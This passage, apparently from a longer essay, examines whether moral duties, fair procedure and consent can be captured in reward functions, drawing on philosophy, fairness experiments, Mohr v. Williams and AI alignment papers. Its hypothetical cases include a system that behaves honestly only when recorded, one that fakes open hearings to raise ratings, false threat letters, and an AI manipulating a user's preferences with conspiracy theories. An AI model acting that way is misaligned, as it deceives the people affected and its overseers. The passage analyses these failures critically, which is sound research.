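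Philosophers consequentialize for different reasons. Portmore wants to keep what he finds attractive about consequentialism without its most unwelcome verdicts. Dreier wants to show that consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories are only different notations for the same moral view. Seth Lazar finds the format useful because it lets him apply decision theory to moral choices under uncertainty. A developer who penalizes lying in a reward function has a reason closest to Lazar's. She needs numbers that produce the right behaviour, and can leave open whether lying is wrong because of its place in a ranking of outcomes.

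### Which theories resist

Brown proves that some moral theories can't be consequentialized. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, from worst to best, and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a better world. He then shows that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: people who face the same options have the same permissible choices.
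- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one never becomes right in a choice where the first is still available.

Side constraints fail the first condition. Suppose we must choose between a world where only I violate a right and a world where only you do. Side constraints require me to choose the second world and you to choose the first.

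The obvious reply is to rank worlds separately for each person. Brown compares this to a race, where everyone has the same goal of winning but each runner achieves it in a different way. He objects that the ranking would then no longer be unique. Nobody ever has to choose between a world from my point of view and a world from yours, so we can change how those two compare without changing what anyone ought to do. Many rankings give the same verdicts, and none of them is *the* good that everybody ought to maximize. This is a serious problem for Dreier's claim that we all aim to maximize the good. It matters much less to a developer, who can use any ranking that gives the right verdicts.

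Theories that forbid acts absolutely can fail the second condition, because every option may violate somebody's right. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible anyway. Martin Peterson would allow a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Every option then ranks below another, so every option is wrong. Brown's definition rules out circular rankings.

Brown illustrates the third condition with a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best available act would. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96 and choosing 80 is wrong. If the option worth 120 is replaced with one worth 60, the threshold falls to 80 and choosing 80 becomes right, although the option worth 100 was available both times. No fixed ranking of outcomes gives both verdicts. An evaluator giving feedback on whether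 an agent did enough also has to know what else the agent could have done, which a record of results may leave out.

Mark Schroeder (not S. Andrew Schroeder) objects to the idea that an outcome can be good relative to a person. "Good relative to Abe" can't mean good *for* Abe, because keeping a promise may leave him much worse off. It can't mean good in Abe's opinion either, because then people who didn't mind lying would have no duty to be honest. According to Schroeder, this leaves us with no clear idea of agent-relative goodness and no reason to think that maximizing it has the same appeal as doing what is best.

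Portmore answers that the best outcome relative to Abe is the one Abe has most reason to prefer. We do make such judgements. If a rescuer can save only one of two groups of drowning people, a mother whose child is in the smaller group may rightly hope that he saves that group, even if he ought to save the larger one. According to Schuessler, Dreier answers that "good relative to Abe" is a theoretical term like "electron", which gets its meaning from its role in a theory.

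Dreier's answer may be enough if we only want a representation. As an explanation of why promises bind us, it faces an objection that goes back to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross. Perhaps Abe should prefer to keep his promise *because* breaking it would be wrong, in which case the ranking depends on the duty it was meant to explain. Portmore thinks instead that our reasons for preferring outcomes explain our reasons for acting. He can even accept Howard's view that the wrongness of killing comes ultimately from the victim's value. On his account, that value gives you a reason to prefer not to use the victim as a means, and the preference explains the duty. But anyone who builds the ranking by the Footian Procedure needs the moral verdicts before starting.

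Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that Aristotelian and Kantian ethics resist consequentializing for another reason. On these theories, whether someone acts rightly can depend on their reasons for acting. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee. The gangster does what a just customer would do, but he doesn't act justly, because he would keep any extra change and leave without paying if he learned that the security camera was broken. A ranking of outcomes that includes only the payment doesn't capture this verdict. If we add the right reasons to the ranking, the best outcome is that the agent does the right thing for the right reasons, which Hurley thinks simply restates the original theory.

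Portmore's version of Kantian ethics deals only with whether an act is right, whatever the motive. This is defensible, but it leaves out part of what Hurley says a Kantian wants to claim. Motives are also hard to learn from approved acts. An assistant that tells the truth only on recorded calls gets the same marks as one that is honest everywhere. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to see what each does when it believes nobody is recording.

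### Who supplies the label

Consequentializing therefore doesn't show that a system could learn these duties just by tracking results for long enough. In the call centre, the lie about head office counts as $-10$ as soon as the assistant tells it. We could learn more about the lie's effects from a year of customer records, but they wouldn't change the $-10$, which is the part of the outcome that makes the lie wrong.

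Whoever or whatever labels a lie needs information about the act. The transcript shows that the assistant said head office was listening, but the evaluator also needs to know that nobody was. To apply an agent-relative penalty, she needs to know who said it, and to make the penalty time-relative, she needs to know when. An automated check could do some of this if its designer knew what to look for.

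### What a reward function can express

Even if evaluators see everything, a Markov reward function may be unable to express what they want. Markov rewards depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis says that we can think of every goal as maximizing expected return. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea for Markov rewards on three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express in the given environment.

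One example is a robot on a grid that may move in any of four directions, as long as it never changes direction. If the state contains only the robot's position, no reward function can rank all four acceptable policies above every policy that changes direction.

A smaller example, adapted from a two-state task in the same paper, shows why. An AI mediator must give a landlord and a tenant one of two speaking slots each, in either order. The state contains only the slot number. Let $L_1$ and $T_1$ be the rewards for calling the landlord or the tenant in slot 1, and $L_2$ and $T_2$ the rewards in slot 2, after any discount.

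| Who speaks | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord, then tenant | $L_1 + T_2$ | Yes |
| Tenant, then landlord | $T_1 + L_2$ | Yes |
| Landlord twice | $L_1 + L_2$ | No |
| Tenant twice | $T_1 + T_2$ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to $L_1 + T_1 + L_2 + T_2$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable returns higher than both unacceptable ones, because the first total would then be larger than the second.

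Enlarging the state fixes this, as it did for the promise to keep a document private. If the state also records who spoke first, the designer can give 1 point in slot 2 for calling the person who hasn't spoken and 0 for calling the same person again. Both acceptable hearings then score 1, and both unacceptable ones score 0. The designer again has to know beforehand what to record, and waiting to see whether the dispute stays settled wouldn't help.

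Computer scientists have developed ways to add such memory. A reward machine is an automaton that moves between a finite number of internal states as events happen and gives rewards that depend on its current state. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), it can express a reward that depends on history only through which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. It can easily express a rule such as "the tenant must have spoken before the mediator decides". It can express "both sides must speak equally often" only if the hearing has a maximum length, because a machine with finitely many states can't keep an unlimited count.

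Another option is to score the whole trajectory at once. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) allows this because it doesn't assume that a person's valuation of a trajectory can be split into rewards for single steps. An evaluator who watches the whole hearing can approve it if both sides spoke.

Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. But random sets are a poor guide to what people want. The results also concern only representation, not learning, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that expressivity is just one of the questions we can ask about a way of stating goals.

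Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the general conditions under which a Markov reward is sufficient. They start from preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: we can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go in circles.
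- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns time. If we add the same first step to two histories, the difference in value between them may shrink or stay the same, but it can't reverse. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when a suitable reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ exist, with the value of a history given by

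$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step and $h$ is the rest of the history. The mediation example violates the fifth condition because the first step reverses the preference. It is better to call the tenant after the landlord has spoken, and the landlord after the tenant has. Bowling and colleagues also cover cases where the designer observes more than the agent does and computes the reward from those observations. A designer can therefore penalize the lie about head office even if the system's own input contains no sign that it was false.

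An absolute ban on lying has a different problem, because it breaks continuity. Suppose an honest small sale earns 1 point, an honest large sale earns 3, and a lie loses 1,000. An agent that maximizes expected reward will give up a guaranteed small sale for a chance at the large one as long as the risk of having to lie is below about 1 in 500. Raising the penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. Someone who treats the ban as absolute would refuse the gamble however small the risk. Adding history to the state doesn't help, because an agent that remembers everything can still find the gamble worthwhile. Bowling and colleagues show that goals which maximize one reward subject to a limit on another can break both continuity and independence, so a developer who wants a true side constraint may have to impose it separately from the reward.

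## A hearing held after the decision: fair procedure without influence on results

A ban on lying limits what an agent may do. Fair procedure also gives something to the people a decision affects, usually a chance to state their case before an official decides. The value of a hearing is quite easy to explain by its long-run effects. The official may learn facts she would have missed, and people who have had their say are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them.

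But people can object to a missing hearing even when they win. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) retell a case from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in which a court dismissed a woman's traffic ticket. She got the best result the court could give her but left angry because the judge had never heard her evidence, which she thought was compelling. She may have valued the hearing itself, or she may have worried about how the court would treat her next time. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs a hearing that can't affect the result.

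### Speaking before and after the decision

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley ran such an experiment, published in 1990 as *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter set students a work goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion of the goal before the experimenter decided on it, some only after it was final, and the rest not at all. The students then rated how fairly the experimenter had set the goal.

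| When students could speak | Could they influence the goal? | Fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Yes | Highest |
| After the decision | No | Middle |
| Never | No | Lowest |

Students who spoke too late had no more influence over the goal than students who never spoke, so the difference between their ratings shows that they valued speaking for more than its influence. Psychologists call this the non-instrumental value of being heard. The higher rating for speaking beforehand suggests that influence matters too, although people may also find it slightly rude when someone asks for their opinion after deciding.

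The result was a problem for an influential explanation by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker. In the 1970s they found that people generally preferred trials where each side presents its own evidence to trials where the judge investigates. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which mainly means control over what the judge hears. They thought people in a serious dispute are willing to leave the decision to a judge but want to control the evidence because it helps them get a fair verdict. If that were the whole explanation, people would not value a chance to speak after the verdict.

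Later researchers accepted both kinds of value and asked when each one matters. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak depended partly on what the authority hearing their grievance was like. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants appraised their own written assignments, and the researchers promised them different, randomly assigned amounts of influence over the final evaluation. Participants who appreciated the chance to speak also tended to perceive more justice. This correlation is weaker evidence than the 1990 experiment because both measures were self-reported, and someone who already thinks a process is fair may appreciate every part of it more.

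The students' ratings would show whether the experimenter had listened to them afterwards, but their goals wouldn't. Suppose a benefits office trains an AI system on claimants' ratings, minus a penalty for staff time. In this invented example, claimants give 2 points if nobody hears them, 4 if the office hears them after deciding and 6 if it hears them before. The penalty for a hearing before the decision is 3 points, because staff have to reconsider the claim. A hearing afterwards has no penalty, because claimants only fill in a form that nobody reads. The scores are then 2 for no hearing, 4 for a hearing afterwards and 3 for a hearing before, so the system learns to hold hearings after the decision.

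It could do even better by deciding first and letting claimants think the decision was still open, which would earn all 6 points without giving anything up. A 1987 study by Tyler suggests why this might work. He found that a chance to speak could make people feel fairly treated even when they had little influence, but it mattered that they believed the authority had considered what they said. Someone who claims once in ten years probably won't discover the pretence, so a longer record wouldn't help.

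### Fair treatment and obedience

Tyler's best-known work supports the instrumental side. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who saw these authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

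If fair treatment produces acceptance and obedience, a city has a practical reason to provide it. Drivers who feel that the court heard them may pay their fines without a second letter and be more willing to help the police later. A system trained on several years of records of these outcomes could learn to give people a hearing. But Tyler relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and law-abiding people may already think better of the police. The second interviews help address this possibility but can't rule it out.

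Fair procedure can be useful to an authority partly because the people under it care about more than the result, and its usefulness doesn't explain why they care. A driver who accepts a fine after a fair hearing does so because she thinks the court treated her properly, not because she wants to reduce the city's enforcement costs. If drivers cared only about the size of the fine, a hearing that left it unchanged would do little to make them pay.

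Obedience is also a poor measure of fairness, because people can obey for other reasons. Suppose 60% of drivers pay on time without a hearing, 75% pay after one, and 80% pay after a letter that falsely threatens them with prison. A system trained to maximize on-time payment would send the letter. Even where hearings are the best way to get people to pay, they may persuade people to pay fines they don't owe.

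### Unequal results from a fair draw

Researchers can use lotteries to study fair procedure without giving participants a chance to speak. *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2006) begins with a game in which two players both gain by coordinating but disagree about how. One player makes a proposal, and the other accepts or rejects it. Players accepted and rejected proposals in similar patterns whether the researchers added an equal split or an unbiased lottery to the possible proposals. They accepted an equal chance of the larger payoff as a substitute for an equal payoff.

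Their second game used random offers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draw gives one player £8 and the other £2. An unbiased draw gives each player a 50% chance of the £8, so each receives £5 on average. A draw that gives the first player a 95% chance raises his average to £7.70 and lowers the second player's to £2.30. Once the second player has drawn £2, she can either take the money or reject the offer, whichever draw was used. But Bolton and colleagues found that players accepted an unequal split more readily when it came from an unbiased draw.

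None of the models of fairness and reciprocity available at the time could explain both results. One of them, ERC, assumes that people care about how much they get and how that compares with what others get. On that assumption, £2 against £8 is equally unattractive whichever draw produced it. The economists extended ERC to allow for fair procedures, but only after seeing the results, so those results can't confirm the extension. The published version, *Fair Procedures* (2005), concludes that procedural fairness is distinct from fairness in the allocation, although the two are linked.

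An outcome record can include whether players accepted an offer, so a system trained to get its offers accepted could learn from these players to use unbiased draws. But if the players saw the £2 and not the odds, the system would not learn to favour a fair draw over a rigged one.

### One treat and two children

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair chance can matter even when the expected value of the results is the same. In 1989 Mark Machina illustrated the argument with a family example. A mother has two children, Ann and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright.

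Let the outcome be worth 1 whichever child gets the treat. The coin then has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1$$

which is the same as giving the treat directly to Ann or to Ben. The mother's preference for the coin breaks the independence axiom of expected utility. She is indifferent between Ann getting the treat and Ben getting it. If we mix each of these half and half with Ben getting it, the first becomes the coin toss and the second is still Ben getting it for certain. By the axiom, this mixing shouldn't change how the two compare, so she should still be indifferent, but she prefers the toss.

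We can repair this by including the procedure in the description of each outcome, much as consequentializers do with duties. "Ann gets the treat because her mother chose her" is worth 1, and "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" is worth $1 + f$, where $f$ is the value of fairness. The same values apply to Ben. The toss is then worth $1 + f$, and preferring it breaks no axiom.

The repair has three problems. If we can add anything we like to the description of an outcome, we can make almost any pattern of choices fit the axiom, so satisfying it tells us very little. The theory also normally relies on how the mother would rank each outcome if she could have it for certain, but she can't be certain that Ann will get the treat by a fair toss. And, as with the Footian Procedure, we know to add $f$ only because we already think the toss is fairer.

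Machina also considered what happens after the toss. Suppose Ann wins, and Ben argues that their mother should toss again because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the treat. If their mother considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, and she would never give the treat to either child. She can sensibly answer that Ben has had his chance. As with the mediator's two speaking slots, a Markov reward can express this answer only if the state includes what happened earlier.

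You can't tell from a record of who ate one treat whether the mother tossed a coin. A record of 100 treats would reveal if she always chose Ann. But a system trained to give both children the same number still wouldn't learn to toss coins, because tossing leaves one child ahead by about 8 treats on average, while taking turns leaves no gap. Taking turns may be just as fair for treats, but two patients who need the same donated kidney can't take turns.

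Even a detailed record of an allocation may not reveal the procedure that produced it. Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, gives an example in which three people take turns choosing from four items. The second person gets an item worth 8 to him. A different allocation would give him one worth 9 and leave the other two people as well off as before, but Hosseini suggests that people may still find the first allocation fairer because it came from a fair procedure. But turn-taking could have produced either allocation, because the person who chooses first values two of the items equally. If she had taken the other one, the second person would have got the item worth 9.

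### Equal say in a bandit problem

Caiata and colleagues tried to define fair procedure precisely enough for a machine to optimize. They used a multi-agent bandit. In this problem, a system repeatedly chooses one of several options, and each choice gives everyone affected a reward, which can differ from person to person. A policy assigns each option a probability of being chosen.

They define procedural fairness as equal say. Each of $N$ people controls $1/N$ of the total probability, all of which must go to that person's favourite option, or be divided among their favourites if several options tie. The procedural score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of a policy we can account for in this way.

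Suppose three colleagues share a radio. Two enjoy only jazz and one enjoys only folk. Each gets a reward of 1 when music they enjoy is playing and 0 otherwise. Caiata and colleagues use these rewards to compare equal say with two aims that concern only results.

| Aim | Chance of jazz | Average total reward | Procedural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| Equal rewards | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/6 |
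| Highest total reward | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

The policy with the highest total reward plays jazz all day. Its lead over equal say grows by a third of a point every round, so a longer horizon wouldn't lead a system that maximizes the total to start playing folk. Anyone who knew the colleagues' tastes could see from a long record that one of them never gets his music, but training on the total wouldn't penalize that.

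The full comparison added three objectives that combine efficiency with some concern for people who do badly. Egalitarian welfare maximizes the lowest expected reward, Nash welfare maximizes the product of everyone's expected rewards, and the generalized Gini index gives more weight to people with lower rewards. Across 7,776 artificial problems, the policy that maximized total reward had an average procedural score of 0.78, and the other outcome-based policies scored between 0.67 and 0.87. By comparison, equal say lowered total reward only slightly, to an average of 97% of the highest possible total.

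In one test, 50 Mechanical Turk workers ranked four pictures by the number of dots in them, and the researchers converted the rankings into rewards. The reward-maximizing policy scored only 0.38 on procedure. If it always picks the same option, as such a policy normally does, that option was the favourite of 19 of the 50 workers. A policy that gave the workers equal say achieved 90% of the highest total reward. The test shows how the method handles real disagreement, but it does not measure how much the workers wanted a say.

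The definition is also strict. In one of the paper's examples, the first person values the two options at 1 and 0.99, and the second values them at 0 and 1. Nash welfare always picks the second option, which gives the first person 0.99 instead of 1. Equal say picks each option half the time, which raises the first person's average to 0.995 and cuts the second person's from 1 to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value representation for its own sake. Many people in the first person's position would surely accept the second option every time, and a procedure that let them do so might be fairer.

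Equal say also doesn't require anybody to speak. The learning algorithm tries the options and infers each person's favourites from their rewards. The procedural score measures influence over the choice, so a hearing after the decision would leave it unchanged, even though such a hearing made the students in the 1990 experiment feel more fairly treated. Influence over the choice is closer to what Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted.

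### A value or a habit

These experiments show that people respond to procedure even when it can't change the immediate result. They may value fair procedure in itself, or they may be following a habit that usually leads to better results.

Cropanzano et al. (2001) review several explanations of why people care about fairness at work. On the instrumental model, employees care because fair procedures lead to better results for them. On the relational model, they care because fair procedures show that the group respects them. On the moral virtues model, they care about fairness as a moral matter. The relational model is hard to classify as being about outcomes or about fairness itself, because people may want respect for its own sake and also expect a group that respects them to treat them better later.

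Fairness heuristic theory, which Cropanzano et al. also discuss, supports the habit reading. People often have to decide whether to trust an authority before they know how it will use its power, and fair treatment is a convenient sign that they can. A student who hears "What do you think of the goal?" may trust the experimenter a little more, even though the goal is already final, because people who ask for our opinion are usually more likely to take it into account.

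Fairness ratings also partly reflect whether people got what they wanted. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge an algorithm that would decide who received a qualification for better-paid work. They randomly told each worker that he or she had passed or failed. Those told they had passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and the result affected ratings more than whether the algorithm had similar error rates across demographic groups. A system trained on such ratings might therefore raise its score more by passing more people than by correcting its bias. Getting a better outcome doesn't explain the 1990 result, though, because speaking after the decision didn't get the students an easier goal.

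A better test of the two readings would repeat the useless hearing many times with the same people. If they were following a habit, their ratings should fall as they learned that speaking never changed anything. Ratings that stayed high would favour the view that they valued being heard in itself. But a habit can also turn into a value. People probably like sweet food because sugar provides energy, yet they also enjoy sweeteners that provide none, and they aren't mistaken about liking the taste. On balance, the evidence shows that people want more from a hearing than influence over the present decision, but not that they would still want one if hearings had never been useful to anyone.

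Even if the habit reading is right, a system trained on outcomes might not acquire the habit. On that reading, people keep the habit even when it brings no benefit, which is why a late hearing still raised the students' ratings. But training can separate those cases from the rest. If hearings before a decision improve the results, and hearings afterwards take ten minutes and change nothing in the record, the system will learn to hold only the earlier ones.

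## Successful surgery without consent: control and approval given afterwards

A hearing lets people influence a decision that somebody else makes. Consent gives them more control, because nothing happens unless they agree. In 1905 the Minnesota Supreme Court had to decide whether a surgeon wrongs his patient by operating successfully on an ear she hadn't agreed to let him touch.

Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, about her right ear. He found a polyp and signs of diseased bone, and she agreed to an operation on it. He hadn't been able to examine her left ear fully, so she went to the hospital believing nothing was wrong with it. Once she was unconscious, he examined the left ear again and found it was the worse of the two, with dead bone in the inner wall. He decided the right ear didn't need the operation and performed it on the left one instead. Mohr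 sued him for assault and battery.

In *Mohr v. Williams*, Justice Brown described the operation as successful and skilfully performed. Mohr said it had badly damaged her hearing, but her case didn't depend on this. The court held that operating without her consent, and without an emergency to excuse it, would be assault and battery even if Williams was careful and meant well.

Williams argued that Mohr had consented through Dr Davis, a physician who attended at her request, examined the ear and raised no objection. Brown answered that Mohr had wanted Davis there to calm her fears about the anaesthetic, and left the question to the jury. Williams also claimed that the operation was an emergency. Brown accepted that a surgeon may treat an unconscious accident victim, or extend an operation if he discovers partway through a danger to the patient's life or health, because the law then treats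 consent as implied. But Williams had found the disease in a separate examination, and the evidence didn't settle whether the left ear could wait.

The benefit of the operation affected only how much Williams might owe. The first jury awarded $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive. A second jury awarded $3,500, but the judge ruled for Williams because he thought there had been an emergency. In *Mohr v. Williams*, Justice Lewis (1906) reversed that ruling but let Williams ask for another trial. Courts later overruled the 1905 case on another point, but a subsequent Minnesota opinion, *Cornfeldt v. Tongen*, still cited it on consent, alongside *Bang v. Charles T. Miller Hospital* (1958).

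Suppose a hospital trains an advisory system to keep the damages it pays low. Because damages depend largely on harm, the system would learn that unauthorized operations lead to low damages when they go well, and to none if the patient never finds out.

### Who may decide

The instrumental account justifies requiring consent partly because patients know their own interests and partly because the requirement deters abuse. Mohr was unconscious when Williams decided that her left ear needed surgery, and Lewis noted that the expert witnesses relied mainly on Williams's own description of what he had found. If surgeons could operate whenever they thought it necessary, a careless or greedy one could claim necessity every time, and few patients could prove him wrong. It is easier to check whether a patient agreed to surgery than whether the surgery was necessary.

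On the other account, consent determines who may decide, regardless of which decision is best. Brown quoted an earlier case on the citizen's right to "the inviolability of his person" and compared consent to a contract that authorizes only a particular operation. A patient who agrees to surgery on one ear keeps the right to decide about the other.

The two accounts disagree when a surgeon can predict very accurately what his patient would say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation is worth 10 points to a patient who would agree to it and −20 to one who would refuse. Asking means waking her and, if she agrees, giving her a second anaesthetic, which costs 2 points. If $p$ is the probability that she would agree, the expected values are

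$$\text{operate without asking: } 10p - 20(1-p) \qquad \text{ask first: } 8p$$

At $p = 0.99$, operating without asking is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 7.92. Asking is better only if $p$ is below about 0.91. A system trained on these outcomes would learn to ask when it was unsure and to go ahead otherwise.

A defender of the instrumental account can reply that surgeons overestimate how well they know their patients, so we should make them ask every time. This is a good reason for a strict rule, but it becomes weaker as surgeons get better at predicting what their patients would choose. On the second account, surgeons must ask even if they can predict the answer perfectly, just as a neighbour needs your permission to take your ladder even if he correctly predicts that you would lend it to him.

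### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making their own decisions, apart from the results. This is hard because control usually has a practical benefit. Someone may keep a decision only because they expect to choose better than anyone else would.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the two with a delegation game. A principal could keep the right to choose between two versions of a project or give that right to an agent whose interests partly conflicted with hers. Whoever held the right also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up control. At that level, she should be indifferent between the gamble she faces if she decides and the one she faces if the agent does.

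Later the economists offered her the same gambles with no decision attached, and measured how much guaranteed money she thought each was worth. If she cared only about payoffs and risk, the two amounts should have been equal. On average, the gamble from delegating was worth about 17% more. Principals had therefore demanded a better gamble before they would let someone else decide, and the difference measures how much they valued the right to decide for its own sake.

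People also give up money to make trivial decisions themselves rather than leave them to a computer. In an experiment reported in *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants picked one of two shapes to win £10 or, in other rounds, to avoid losing £10. The winning shapes were random, so participants were right half the time. They could instead pay an algorithm to choose, and they knew its success rate. In rounds where they could win £10, using an algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £2 was worth about £7 a round, compared with £5 for choosing themselves.

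Delegating was the better option in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only about 29% of all rounds. They kept the choice almost half the time when they should have delegated, but delegated only about 5% of the time when they should have kept it. These mistakes cost them around 70p a round on average, whether they were trying to win money or to avoid losing it. Overconfidence didn't explain the pattern, because the researchers took into account participants' own estimates of their accuracy.

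Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found a similar preference with quiz questions. Participants bet on themselves more often than was justified by their own beliefs about who would answer correctly, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

Most people in these experiments seem to want more than good results. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, found that a majority valued making their own choices even without any practical benefit, while a substantial minority preferred not to choose. In Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, the preference for choosing was widespread in all nine countries, but its strength differed starkly between them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three explanations for this preference in France and Japan: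 independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect, so the motive may be less political than talk of rights suggests.

A designer could build this preference into a reward by adding, say, 15% to the value of any decision that people make for themselves. The system would then take over whenever it could do more than 15% better, as a good surgeon often can. That might suit shape-guessing, but it lets a large enough benefit replace consent. The right to consent also doesn't depend on enjoying choices. A patient who hates making medical decisions can ask her doctor to make them all, but the doctor still needs her permission to do so.

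### Glad afterwards

Unlike the real Anna Mohr, some patients would wake up with better hearing and thank the surgeon. Hindsight feedback would count such an operation as a success. The patient's thanks are good evidence that the operation benefited her, since she now knows more about living with the result. But thanks given afterwards are not permission, and the surgeon may have helped to cause her gratitude.

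This can happen through adaptation. Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients without asking them, and a year later 85 are glad it did. Of 100 similar patients the clinic left alone, 85 are glad they weren't treated. Patients in each group have got used to what happened to them. A system trained only on the treated patients' answers would keep treating people because 85% approved, even though leaving them alone would have earned the same approval. Asking again after ten years wouldn't help if people kept adapting.

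A surgeon can also win approval afterwards through persuasion. The patient can hear how well her ear works now, but she has to rely on him to tell her what would have happened without the operation. If he exaggerates how bad that would have been, she will be more grateful, so a surgeon who wants approval has a reason to exaggerate as well as to operate well.

People can also come to prefer an option because they chose it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. This effect should be weaker when somebody else imposes the treatment. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite studies in which people valued items they had picked more than identical items picked for them. But a patient who agreed under pressure, or because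 of a lie, may believe the choice was hers and so defend it.

If the act changes what she wants, we have to decide whether to judge it by her earlier preferences or her later ones.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. They let the reward function $R_\theta$ depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, meaning everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$. For an interaction of $H$ steps, there are then at least three ways to add up the reward:

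$$\text{initial: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0} \qquad \text{real-time: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t} \qquad \text{final: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}$$

The first measures every step against what the person wanted at the start, the second against what she wants at each moment, and the third, which is approval after the fact, against what she wants at the end.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and being left alone returns him to his natural state. In that state, he scores being shown a theory at −100 and being left alone at 0. As a believer, he scores being shown one at 100. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

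| Whose judgement counts | Leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob at each moment | 0 | 800 |
| Bob at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

Bob objects to the first conspiracy theory when he sees it, so judging each moment separately gives $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$. By the end, he approves of even the first one.

A longer horizon makes this worse. On the real-time measure, showing conspiracies scores a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Over $H$ steps, the average score per step is $100 - 200/H$, which approaches 100 as the initial objection becomes a smaller part of the total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the person's preferences can change only once, and permanently. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the system could achieve without it, causing the change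 scores higher on the real-time measure over a long enough horizon.

The final measure favours the conspiracies even over a single step, because it does not count Bob's original objection. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, where people judge a response after reading it. A response can then get a high rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

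Long horizons do sometimes help. In the same paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline attracts a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid such headlines. This works because clickbait leaves users dissatisfied, whereas Bob ends up content.

Judging by initial preferences protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a believer, it requires the system to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. It can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he would score every step at −10.

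The system's manipulation of Bob could be a reason to discount his later preferences, but the scores don't record it. The same scores could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing, and most of us would trust that boy's later judgement. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence in Bob's example seem desirable. To decide whether to trust someone's later approval, we have to know how they came to give it, including whether anyone deceived or coerced them. Later approval therefore can't replace consent and honesty as standards, because we need those standards to assess the approval.

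### Asking before the act, and limiting influence

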